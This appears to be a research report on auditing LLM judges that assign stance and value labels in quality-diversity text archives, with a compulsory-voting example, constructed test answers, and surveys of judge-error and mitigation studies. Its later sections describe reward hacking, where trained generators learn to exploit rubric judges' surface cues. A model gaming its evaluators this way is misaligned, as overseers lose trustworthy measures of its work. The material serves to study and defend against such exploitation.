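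There is less evidence that models respond to indirect signs of who is writing. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, 2025) compared five older models' results on tweets in African American English and standard American English. The abstract reports significant stereotypes, including a link between African American English and opposition to Trump, but the discussion of the dialect results describes "very little bias", with only small effects. The paper also reports that models wrongly associated simple writing with support for legal marijuana, while for abortion the effect of reading difficulty was close to zero.

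### Attributed views

To answer an objection, a writer normally has to repeat it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, studied such repetition in replies to hate speech and misinformation. One reply says that it is inaccurate to call a vaccine an experimental gene therapy. It repeats the false claim almost word for word, but only to reject it. On average, a reply in their data shared a run of 3.4 words with the original post.

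GPT-4 mistook 20.0% of the replies to hate speech and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation for texts that made the harmful claim themselves. It made the opposite mistake in only about 4% of cases. For misinformation, GPT-3.5 Turbo misread only 8.1% of the replies, but it classed half of the texts that made false claims as merely mentioning them. Judges can therefore misread texts that mention a view, and different judges may err in different directions.

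GPT-4 did better when asked only whether a text was misinformation, wrongly flagging 10.2% of the replies. Neither task is stance detection, and GPT-4 is now an old model. These results are relevant to the voting archive because a good defence of compulsory voting may spend half its length on what opponents say.

Datasets can differ even on the official label for a text that reports someone else's view. Under the SemEval instructions, annotators were to choose "against" if a tweet was merely "echoing somebody else's negative stance", for example in a news story or a quotation. Under the voting archive's definition, such a text takes no side. A judge that matched every SemEval label would therefore misclassify some of these texts in the archive.

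### Which values do models confuse?

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked 20 language models to name the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. On average, the models chose the reference value for 68.3% of the texts and included it in their top three for 89.2%. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, chose the reference value for 85.9%.

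When the models mislabelled a text, they chose a neighbour of the correct value on Schwartz's circle about half the time, twice as often as their general bias towards certain labels would produce. Some pairs of values were confused almost entirely in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of the texts about universalism (concern for all people and nature) as benevolence (concern for people close to the writer), but made the reverse mistake for only 2.9%. If an archive received equal numbers of texts about these two values, roughly a quarter of the texts assigned to the benevolence cell would be about universalism.

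Keywords don't seem to explain most of these misclassifications. Chetvergov and colleagues examined 62 texts for which at least ten models had made the same common error. They traced the errors to broader misreadings of, for example, who benefits from an action or whether someone follows a rule out of obedience or for safety. In one type of error, the models read protective control as a wish to dominate. A judge can therefore misclassify a text's values without any planted word, because it understands the situation slightly differently from a human reader.

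The test texts were probably easier than average, because Chetvergov and colleagues took the highest-scoring texts from those on which two other models agreed. Those models chose the reference labels, and they agreed on only about a third of the 43,165 texts that both had labelled. The task also tests whether a model can identify the value a text expresses, not which value takes priority when two conflict, so a model could do well on it and still misclassify a sentence that praises freedom before giving it up.

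### Five answers about compulsory voting

The constructed answers below show the cues separately. The first sincerely argues against compulsory voting. Each of the others contains one cue that a judge might associate with opposition.

1. "The state should not fine people for staying at home. Someone who likes none of the candidates can say so by not voting, and a vote cast only to avoid a fine tells us nothing."
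2. "It is a disgrace. Politicians whine about low turnout and then do nothing. They are cowards, and they should have started fining non-voters years ago."
3. "Freedom and choice survive only where parliament answers to everyone. A law that requires everyone to vote protects them, so we should have one."
4. "As a firm opponent of compulsory voting, I have looked at what a small fine does. Turnout rises, and parties pay more attention to poorer voters. The state should introduce the fine."
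5. "Critics say that nobody should have to vote and that a forced vote means nothing. They raised both objections the last time parliament discussed the matter, and ministers replied in writing."

| Answer | Cue | Cue-led judge | What the text argues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Against, perhaps with low confidence | Against |
| 2 | Angry tone | Against | For |
| 3 | Opponents' favourite words | Against | For |
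| 4 | Opening declaration | Against | For |
| 5 | Attributed view | Against | Neither |

Answer 2 expresses anger at politicians who let people stay at home, and it argues for fines. Answer 3 uses freedom and choice as reasons for the law. Answer 4 contradicts its own first words. A strict reader might call it incoherent rather than a defence of compulsory voting, but it certainly isn't strong opposition. If it opened with "As a libertarian", the cue would be a persona label, but the mistake would be the same.

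Answer 5 describes a debate without taking a side. The archive has no label for this, so a judge can at best return a value near 0.5. The SemEval instructions would allow an annotator to label the answer "against".

A cue-led judge may put the sincere answer at the greatest disadvantage. That answer is calm, has no slogan and doesn't announce its position, so the judge would find few cues in it and might return 0.2, well short of the last cell on the "against" side. Answers 2, 3 and 4 could reach that cell more easily, and the strongest-looking opposition in the archive would then come from supporters.

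### When readers disagree

Human labels are the usual standard for deciding whether a judge is wrong, but people also disagree about stance. At least eight people labelled each SemEval tweet, and on average 73.1% of them chose the most popular answer. Mohammad and colleagues set aside the 28% of tweets on which fewer than 60% agreed, and average agreement on the rest was 81.9%. Scores on that dataset therefore leave out many of the most debatable tweets. A quality-diversity search doesn't filter out debatable texts, so they can take cells.

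Values are even more contentious. The two people who labelled each Russian text chose the same value only 62.4% of the time, even with definitions and examples to consult. The models were right on 70.6% of the 611 texts where both people confirmed the reference value, and on about 65% of the rest, as calculated from the published figures. If the models' errors were mostly reasonable differences of opinion, this gap should be much wider. A lack of instructions may have contributed more, since the models received only the names of the values.

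People also respond to the cues. In the Austrian experiment, a party name changed the labels that human coders gave. A judge and a human reader may therefore agree because both responded to the same opening declaration.

For the voting archive, it makes sense to call a text mislabelled only if careful readers agree that it belongs elsewhere. Most readers would probably agree about answers 2 and 3. The right label for answer 5 depends on whether reported opposition counts, which anyone building such an archive should decide beforehand.

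### Ordinary text and text that a search has selected

All these studies tested judges on texts such as tweets, manifestos, news articles and forum posts. Researchers sometimes added a cue or chose the clearest examples, but no search had selected the texts based on the cells a judge assigned them to.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a stance or value descriptor stays accurate under quality-diversity search, although relevant work may exist under another name. The closest work is QDAIF's experiment with opinions about vegetables, which loosely count as stances. Bradley and colleagues compared some of the judge's labels with human readers' labels, but the comparison doesn't show whether the judge's labels depended on a text's cues or its content.

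A more recent system, *QD-Rec* (2026), uses quality-diversity search to evolve recommendations. A language model compares each new entry with its nearest neighbours in the archive and decides whether it is novel enough to enter. The archive kept growing throughout the runs, but its semantic diversity changed little after roughly the first 100 evaluations. The paper suggests that the later entries were distinct ideas within an area the archive already covered. A judge that mistook rewordings for new ideas could also produce this result. Because the model judges novelty rather than stance, the experiment provides no direct evidence about stance.

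Error rates measured on ordinary text could be too high or too low for an archive. They could be too high because generated opinion pieces are usually more explicit than tweets, which should make the straightforward ones easier to label, and because newer judges may make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o-mini. They could be too low because tone and stance usually agree in ordinary writing, whereas a search can produce many more exceptions, such as angry defences of compulsory voting.

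## How can one tell whether an archive's diversity is real?

Error rates on tweets and manifestos can't tell a user how many elites in a particular archive are in the wrong cell. For that, somebody has to read the elites. An audit could go as follows:

1. Save the archive at several points in the run, together with every candidate and the label the descriptor judge gave it.
2. Have the same generator write a similar number of texts without an archive.
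3. Shuffle all the texts, remove their labels, and give them to at least two people and a held-out judge.
4. Calculate the precision of each cell, and recount coverage and the QD score using the new labels.
5. Compare searched with unsearched texts, and early rounds with late ones.
6. Edit some of the texts to find out which features the judge responds to.

### Relabelling the elites blind

The readers shouldn't know a text's cell, quality score or round. They should be able to answer "neither", an option the descriptor judge didn't have.

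They also need to check whether a text argues for the stance it declares. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) has a rubric with a category for responses that state a stance at the beginning and then give evidence that contradicts it. The category also includes responses whose evidence lacks a proper source, which is irrelevant to the voting archive. For that archive, it would be enough to ask which side the text claims to take and which side its reasons support. If the answers differ, the text may be a mislabelled elite, and the stated stance may be the cue that misled the judge.

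The precision of a cell is the share of texts filed there that belong there. One archive can't provide this figure, since it has only one elite per cell. The auditor can pool the elites from several runs, which measures the archives, or sample the texts that the judge assigned to the cell during one run, which measures the judge. If 10 out of 20 texts belong in a cell, the 95% confidence interval for its precision runs from 30% to 70%, so a sample of 20 can distinguish a very bad cell from a very good one but not much more.

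### Recounting coverage

Robotics researchers have a related problem, because the same robot can behave differently each time it runs. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls an archive "illusory" if solutions are in cells that don't match their expected behaviour. The researchers correct the archive by re-evaluating every solution many times, placing each in a new archive according to its average descriptor, and keeping the best solution in each cell. Earlier work typically used 50 repetitions, according to *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*.

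Having the judge label the same text 50 times averages out random noise, but it doesn't correct a consistent error, such as mistaking angry supporters for opponents. A text archive therefore needs labels from another source. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) does something similar for robots. Its search uses descriptors inferred by a language model, but the researchers measure coverage on an expert-designed grid.

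Suppose the voting archive has one axis for five stances and another for four kinds of argument (liberty, turnout, fairness and cost), and the search has filled all 20 cells with texts of quality 0.8. Suppose also that readers agree with every label for the kind of argument but find that nine of the stance labels are wrong.

| Stance | Cells filled, as reported | Texts that belong where they are | Precision | Cells filled after relabelling |
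|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly against | 4 | 1 | 25% | 1 |
| Mildly against | 4 | 1 | 25% | 2 |
| Neutral | 4 | 2 | 50% | 3 |
| Mildly for | 4 | 3 | 75% | 3 |
| Strongly for | 4 | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 55% | 13 |

Two of the nine misfiled texts belong in cells whose own elites were also misfiled, so they fill those cells. The other seven belong in cells that already have a correct text. Coverage therefore falls from 20 cells to 13, and the QD score falls from 16 to 10.4. The average precision of 55% would mislead a user who wanted strong opposition, because only one in four texts in the strong-opposition row matches its label.

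The count of thirteen may understate what the search produced. The search could have generated a genuine attack on compulsory voting and discarded it because a misfiled text in the same cell had a higher quality score. Relabelling the discarded candidates would recover such texts.

The original voting archive can't be recounted cell by cell, because it has 20 narrow cells on one axis and no reader can distinguish a text at 0.981 from one at 0.986. For the comparison with human readers in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley and colleagues grouped the 20 cells into two opposing categories and a neutral one. A held-out judge could return a probability, but its probabilities may cluster in different places from the original judge's, in which case the same cell edges would put many texts in different cells even if both judges agreed on every stance.

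### Did the search cause the errors?

If readers agree with only 60% of an archive's labels, the judge may be poor at the task even without the search. The effect of the search is the difference between this figure and readers' agreement with the judge's labels on texts the same generator wrote without the search. If agreement on those texts is also 60%, the search has done no measurable harm. If the search prompts include a target cell, the prompts for the comparison texts should too.

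An archive also spreads its texts over rare cells, where precision is lower even if no elite ever enters a prompt. To help separate this effect from that of feeding elites back into prompts, the auditor can create a third group by filing the unsearched texts in an empty grid under the usual rules and relabeling the winners. If agreement is lower for these winners than for all the unsearched texts, the drop comes from selection. If the searched archive fills much the same cells but has even lower agreement, the likely cause is the feedback of elites into prompts.

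Another check is to plot agreement against the number of iterations. Errors that become more common during the run, as the false skill comments did in ACES, suggest that the archive is spreading a cue. The plot should show only the texts admitted in each period, because the whole archive also includes elites from much earlier rounds.

### How many texts does the comparison need?

To compare two independent groups with agreement rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of texts in each group is

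n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 is for 80% power, which means the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% requires n = 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04 ≈ 78, or about 80 texts per group. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% requires about 290 per group.

With 30 texts in each group, the test would miss the larger drop about 60% of the time. Bradley and colleagues compared the judge's labels with human labels only 30 times per method, so the similar agreement rates they found for searched texts (83%) and texts from a fixed prompt (80%) don't rule out a substantial effect.

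The formula assumes that the texts are independent, but elites from one run often share ancestors and may share the same misleading phrase. If m texts come from each run and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the required number of texts grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 elites per run and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the auditor would need about 230 elites, or 12 full archives instead of four. Many short runs are therefore more informative than a few long ones, although short runs may end before a cue can spread.

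### The cue test

Relabelling shows that a text is in the wrong cell, but not why. The cue test changes either a suspected cue or the argument while keeping the other fixed. The label should stay the same if the auditor deletes the cue, but change if the auditor reverses the argument.

The fourth of the five constructed answers opened with "As a firm opponent of compulsory voting" and then argued for a fine. To reverse it, the auditor could write that turnout rises but parties pay *no* more attention to poorer voters, and that the state should *not* introduce the fine. With and without the opening phrase, this makes four versions. An imaginary judge gives them these positions on the axis from against (0) to for (1):

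| | Argues for the fine | Argues against the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Without the declaration | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| With the declaration | 0.27 | 0.02 |

In log-odds, reversing the argument moves the result by 4 without the declaration and by 3 with it. Adding the declaration moves it by 3 for the first argument and by 2 for the second. The argument affects this judge's result more than the declaration does, but adding the declaration is still enough to make the judge classify a supporter's text as opposition. The auditor therefore needs to know both which change has the larger effect and whether the cue alone can move a text into another cell.

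The edits are the hard part. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) contains a ready-made prompt that instructs a language model to reverse an argument while keeping at least 90% of the words, changing only the verbs, adjectives or conjunctions that determine which side the text supports, and adding no new reasons. Someone must then check that each edit reversed or preserved the stance as intended. A model can help with this, but it must be tested too. *UNMASK* (2026) tested models for such a role on 1,350 human-labelled samples, measuring separately how often they accepted good edits and how often they rejected bad ones.

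Any edit may slightly affect the judge's output, so the auditor should also test the effect of deleting an irrelevant phrase of similar length. Suppose that, among 80 texts, 14 change label only when the declaration is deleted and 4 only when the irrelevant phrase is deleted. McNemar's test, which compares only these two counts, gives a p-value of 0.03. The comparison needs relatively few texts because each text serves as its own control.

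### Published tests on language-model judges

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both halves of the test in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. Their seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. One set of edits changed only formatting, word order or register, while the other made the claims broader or more confident, for example by removing a hedge. Three people decided whether each edit had made the claim stronger, without knowing which version was edited.

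S is the share of harmless edits that left the verdict unchanged, and R is the share of meaningful edits that changed it. The judges averaged S = 0.945 and R = 0.319, so they were stable but missed about two thirds of the meaningful edits. A judge that gave every text the same label would have a perfect S and an R of zero, so a test that only adds or removes cues can't identify a good judge.

Chen and colleagues also found that harmless edits are difficult to write. Their generator padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. In 67.4% of the first 46 padded items, most annotators thought the padding had changed the strength of the original claim. An automatic filter for such phrases reduced this to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed too often, so the researchers left padding out of the results.

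The low R doesn't carry over directly to stance, since reversing an argument is a much larger change than removing a hedge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested full reversals using 493 pairs of medical answers, with one answer in each pair written to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. The judge's verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7% of pairs. When they reversed the criterion and kept the answer, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for another. The judge was a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B. Another 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reversals, and the researchers checked them only qualitatively, so some of the failures may be due to bad test items.

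Newer judges are less swayed by some irrelevant cues. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested models as quality judges by having them choose the better of two answers. They tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, two from 2024, and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed option instead of writing text. The 2026 language models hardly reacted to the order of the answers, but they reacted to emotional tone at least as strongly as the 2024 models did. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, though some of the drop may have come from the rewriting making answers less clear.

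Their design has three features worth copying:

- They sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the verdicts that changed by chance. Without this correction, the typical typed decision model looked more robust than the typical 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests. With it, the number was three.
- They put cues on both answers. An invented citation on the worse answer raised the typical typed decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, because these models distrusted the citations. On the better answer, it lowered accuracy to 41%. In the voting archive, the auditor should likewise add an angry tone to both supporters' and opponents' texts.
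- They recorded probabilities as well as verdicts. For four of the cues, the typical typed decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts without changing the verdict. The top tenth of QDAIF's axis contains eight of the 20 cells, so a shift too small to change the verdict could still change the cell.

A judge's stated reasons cannot replace these tests, because they can omit what influenced its judgement. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached labels such as "human" or "LLM" to identical texts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured texts labelled "human", but their explanations almost never mentioned the label.

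Fewer studies test stance directly. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) found that models' judgments on political content shifted after rewrites that reversed the meaning and after some that preserved it. Larger models switched sides less often but moved towards neutral more often, which a count of reversed labels would miss. In one example from *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), four models correctly classified a tweet as favourable to a vaccine, but all misclassified it after the researchers added a claim about vaccine efficacy. One chosen example can't establish an error rate, and none of these tests used texts that a quality-diversity search had selected.

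### Where the new labels can be wrong

A held-out judge may share the first judge's errors, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that a label is right. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) report that 50 judges matched human labels only 45.6% of the time on a benchmark where the better-looking answer is always the worse one.

A held-out judge can still reduce how much people need to read. Suppose it agrees with the original labels of 150 elites and disagrees with 50. People read 40 from each group and find that 36 labels are right in the first sample but only 10 in the second. The archive's estimated precision is (150 × 0.90 + 50 × 0.25) / 200, or about 74%. The estimate relies on the human labels alone, so errors shared by the models don't bias it.

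Human labels are least certain near neutral. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, two annotators sorted each text as one of two opposites or as neutral, and they chose the same category for 73% of the texts. The judge matched them on 82% of those texts, and on 95% when the agreed category wasn't neutral. Leaving out disputed texts therefore overstates a judge's accuracy, while counting them all as errors understates it. An auditor can instead report a range, counting disputed labels first as all wrong and then as all right. If 50 of 80 labels are right, 14 are wrong and readers disagree about 16, precision is between 62.5% and 82.5%.

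Readers can take the cue test too. If deleting a text's opening declaration also changes the labels they give, those labels can't show whether the judge was wrong to rely on the declaration.

### Training a model on the archive

The harm from wrong labels probably depends on whether the labels are part of the training data. *EliteReplay* trains a model to write database queries and keeps showing it queries from an archive so that it doesn't forget less common solutions. A language model labels the approach each query takes, and the label helps decide which cell of the archive the query goes in. The training examples contain only the question and a query that returned the right result, so a wrong label can't teach the model a wrong query, but it can waste a cell on a near-copy or make two different approaches compete for the same cell.

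The archive did help. In 128 attempts per question, the trained model found 9.1 different correct strategies on average, compared with 7.4 when the archive held ordinary samples. The researchers identified strategies from the structure of the queries, without using the labeller, so wrong labels can't have inflated this count. But they didn't vary the labeller's accuracy, so the study doesn't show how much harm its errors did.

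The risk would be greater if someone used the voting archive to train a model to write texts taking any requested stance. In the relabelled example, three of the four texts under "strongly against" belong elsewhere. If they all begin with the same declaration, the model could learn to write the declaration instead of the argument. This is an inference, since no published experiment seems to have tested it.

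The nearest evidence concerns stance classifiers. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupted 10%, 30% and 50% of three datasets, either by changing labels or by replacing words such as "oppose" with "support" while keeping the label. The paper suggests that these mismatches hurt methods trained by contrasting examples more than a method that relies on a language model's own reasoning. An archive's errors could be worse than arbitrary ones, because if many wrongly labeled texts share a cue, the model can learn a consistent false rule from it. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model on the archive with its original labels and another on the same texts with corrected labels, then ask readers who don't know which copy wrote each text to judge which one writes the requested stance.

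## Which changes make the descriptor judge harder to exploit?

By the time an audit finds a mislabelled elite, the search may have used it hundreds of times as an example in later prompts. Keeping such texts out of the archive requires changing the judge or how the search uses the judge's labels. Researchers have tested most of these changes on quality judges, so their results don't transfer directly to a descriptor judge.

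Compute matters because the descriptor judge reads every candidate. The table shows roughly how much compute each change needs for the voting archive, with 20 cells and 2,000 candidates, compared with the usual 2,000 descriptor calls. The last column refers to the three ways mislabelled elites arise: selection among chance errors, inheritance from mislabelled parents, and instruction.

| Change | Judge calls | What it mainly blocks |
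|---|---|---|
| Second judge for every text | 2,000 more | Selection |
| Second judge only for texts about to enter the archive | From about 100 more | Selection, some inheritance |
| Five labels per text from the same judge | 8,000 more | Selection, if the errors are random |
| Four separate questions about each text | None more in a single call, 6,000 more in separate calls | Some instruction and inheritance |
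| Descriptor learned from human comparisons | 2,000 fewer | Some instruction |
| Descriptor computed by a program | 2,000 fewer | Depends on the formula |
| Retraining the judge three times | 60 more, to relabel the elites | Inheritance of known cues |
| Comparing each text with reference texts | Up to 18,000 more | Some selection |

### A second judge

The simplest change is to admit a text only if a second judge assigns it the same broad stance. In the earlier example, 20 of the 2,000 candidates were strongly against compulsory voting. The first judge assigned 18 of them and 99 other texts to the cell for that stance, so 85% of the texts in the cell didn't belong there.

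Suppose the second judge is as accurate as the first. If their errors are independent, both accept a wrong text 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. About 5 wrong texts and 16 genuine ones remain, so the share of accepted texts that are wrong falls to 23%. If the judges share half their errors, both accept a wrong text about 2.5% of the time. About 50 wrong texts and 17 genuine ones then remain, so 74% of the accepted texts are wrong.

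For two judges with the same false-acceptance rate b, the general formula is

joint false-acceptance rate = b² + ρb(1 − b)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Sharing half their errors corresponds to a ρ of about 0.47.

The second judge only needs to check texts that would otherwise enter the archive. If 100 texts of random quality arrive at each of 20 cells, each cell gets a new best about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2 times, so the second judge checks about 104 texts instead of 2,000. The real number would be higher, because quality rises during a search and each rejection leaves a weaker text in the cell, but it should stay far below 2,000.

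This check also limits inheritance, because a text that misleads only one judge never becomes an example. It is much less effective against false declarations. In the earlier example of instruction, the judge accepted 80% of the texts that opened with a false declaration, and 41% of all accepted texts were false. Adding a second judge with independent errors would lower the false share only to 37%. If the second judge accepted exactly the same declarations as the first, the false share would rise to 43%, because the second judge would also reject some genuine texts.

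### What ensembles can and cannot remove

The idea of using more than one judge comes from work on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed using several reward models together. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), one version used the lowest score in the group, and another took the variance between scores into account. Requiring two descriptor judges to agree is similar to using the lowest score.

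*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reports that ensembles did better than single reward models in tests, especially when their members were pretrained separately. But models trained against the ensembles still raised their scores without improving, because all the reward models made similar errors.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this by splitting each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and a part u that is its own. For J judges whose individual errors are independent and equally variable,

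variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

Adding judges shrinks only the individual part of the error, u. Disagreement between judges also depends only on u, so they can agree closely while sharing a large error. Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. Detecting it requires an outside measure of the truth, such as human labels.

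They also had five judges choose the best of 32 answers to each maths problem. A small model that was rarely right wrote the answers. At least one answer was correct on about 37% of the 120 test problems, but choosing by the judges' average score gave a correct answer on only 10%. Single judges did 2.8 percentage points worse on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average.

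### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies.

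*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses the labelling task closest to stance. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, for 1,000 pairs each already labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

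All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Half of the errors on these pairs came from choosing "contradiction" too often. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine models gave the same label, it was wrong 9% of the time. If judges share a bias towards "against", their agreement would be poor evidence of a text's stance on compulsory voting.

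Newer models still seem to share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. They were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing a model from another company hardly helped, since errors were about as correlated between frontier judges from different companies as between three Gemini models.

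The formula for two judges would give a false share of 71% in the "strongly against" cell with Kohli's correlation, and 77% with the higher correlation found by Hossain and colleagues. Both correlations come from other tasks with higher error rates than the 5% in the example, so these percentages are rough estimates. The correlations still suggest that two judges could easily share half their errors.

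A very different second judge isn't necessarily better. The errors of frontier models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66% of the time. If such a judge wrongly accepted 34% of texts and missed 34% of the genuine ones, the false share would be about 80%, despite the nearly unrelated errors. A different kind of model also may not make different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of a decision model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort.

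### Should the judge come from another model family?

ACES used GPT-3.5 both to write puzzles and to label them. Using a judge from another model family seems sensible, because models trained in similar ways may associate the same words with the same stance. The available studies test whether a judge prefers answers from its own family, which is a different question.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of older open-weight models judge their own and each other's answers, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. Answers from a judge's own family were also easier for it to predict. Controlling for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity caused the effect.

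Other results vary by model. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own family than other judges were. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable advantage for a model's own text.

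In an archive, this bias would mainly affect the quality judge, which might favour a fluent mislabelled elite because its style is familiar. The bias wouldn't by itself change a text's label from "for" to "against". Using a descriptor judge from a different model family is an easy precaution, but the work on correlated errors is a better guide to how much it might help.

### Asking the same judge again

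Robotics researchers use re-evaluation to correct a finished archive, but it can also be done during the search. Flageat and Cully's *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* deals with archives whose measurements vary between trials. According to Guo and colleagues, a later version, *Extract-QD Framework* (2025), periodically takes elites out of the archive and evaluates them again. A solution that got in because of one lucky measurement can then lose its place.

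For text, a judge's reading can be written as

reading = true position + bias for this text + random noise

Averaging n independent readings divides the variance of the noise by n but leaves the bias unchanged. Suppose the angry defence of compulsory voting has a true log-odds value of +2, but its tone lowers the judge's reading by 5. The average of many readings approaches −3, which puts the text at about 0.05, on the "against" side.

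How much repetition helps therefore depends on whether the judge's 5% false-acceptance rate comes from random errors or from the same texts each time. If the judge has a fresh 5% chance of accepting a wrong text at each reading, a majority vote over five readings accepts only 0.12% of wrong texts, and the false share in the "strongly against" cell falls from 85% to about 10%. If it always misreads the same 5% of texts, the false share stays at about 85% despite five times as many calls.

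Having the judge label 200 texts twice is a quick way to test whether repeated readings help. If nearly all the labels match, further readings are useless. This is likely for a system like QDAIF, which reads the judge's probabilities directly, so an identical prompt should give almost the same value. Rewording the question or swapping the order of the labels would produce more variation, but every version might still treat anger as opposition.

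Re-evaluating only the elites takes far fewer calls. Relabelling 20 elites after every 100 rounds takes 400 calls in a run of 2,000 rounds. Relabelling can remove a text that got in by chance, but perhaps only after that text has served as an example.

### Asking for the passage that carries the stance

The judge could also have to find evidence for its label. For the voting archive, it might answer four questions:

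1. Which sentence states, in the text's own voice, what the state should do?
2. Which side does that sentence support?
3. Which sentences give reasons, and which side do they support?
4. Does any passage support the other side, and if so, does the text reject it?

A program can check that the quoted sentences occur in the text and admit the text to the archive only if the answers to questions 2 and 3 agree. The constructed answer that opened with "As a firm opponent of compulsory voting" ended with "The state should introduce the fine." That sentence answers question 1, so the text counts as support. The text that only reported a debate has no such sentence, so the program can reject it instead of placing it near the middle of the archive.

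This targets the instruction route, because a declaration alone is no longer enough to get a label. A generator could still add a false recommendation, but it would also need matching reasons. If it supplied both and dealt with the opposing arguments, the text would come close to being a real, if weak, attack on compulsory voting. The method fails when the judge accepts a poor answer to one of the questions, such as a quoted objection that the text only attributes to critics.

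Studies of rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one, show how often this can happen. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on rubric scores for medical and scientific answers. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied and measured how many a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

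| Judge used in training | Subject | Share rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

The choice of judge made a large difference, though the panel may share some errors with both judges. The most common failure, at 33% of cases, was accepting an answer that met only one of two requirements in a criterion. This happened even though the instructions told the judge to accept a criterion only if all its parts were met, and to explain each verdict. It would therefore be safer for the voting archive to put each requirement in its own question. In another 21% of cases, the answer was only on the right topic.

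Rubrics can also omit important faults. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to rewarding answers for containing something, and only 9% to penalising errors or unwanted content. In the medical run with the stronger judge, panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. Question 4 matters for a similar reason, since the other three could miss a passage that undermines the apparent stance.

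### Which cues does a generator find first?

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied surface cues by adding a known bias to the reward. A second judge gave a bonus for one feature, such as particular words, a fixed format or self-praise. The trained model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight feature-dataset combinations.

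On one dataset, the model began exploiting the word bonus at about step 116, the format bonus at step 301 and the self-praise bonus at step 478. Early in training, successful answers were slightly more likely than others to contain the rewarded words and less likely to contain self-praise. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a cue sooner if it already accompanies good work. If the same holds for an archive, cues that often accompany real opposition, such as anger or talk of freedom, need the closest watching.

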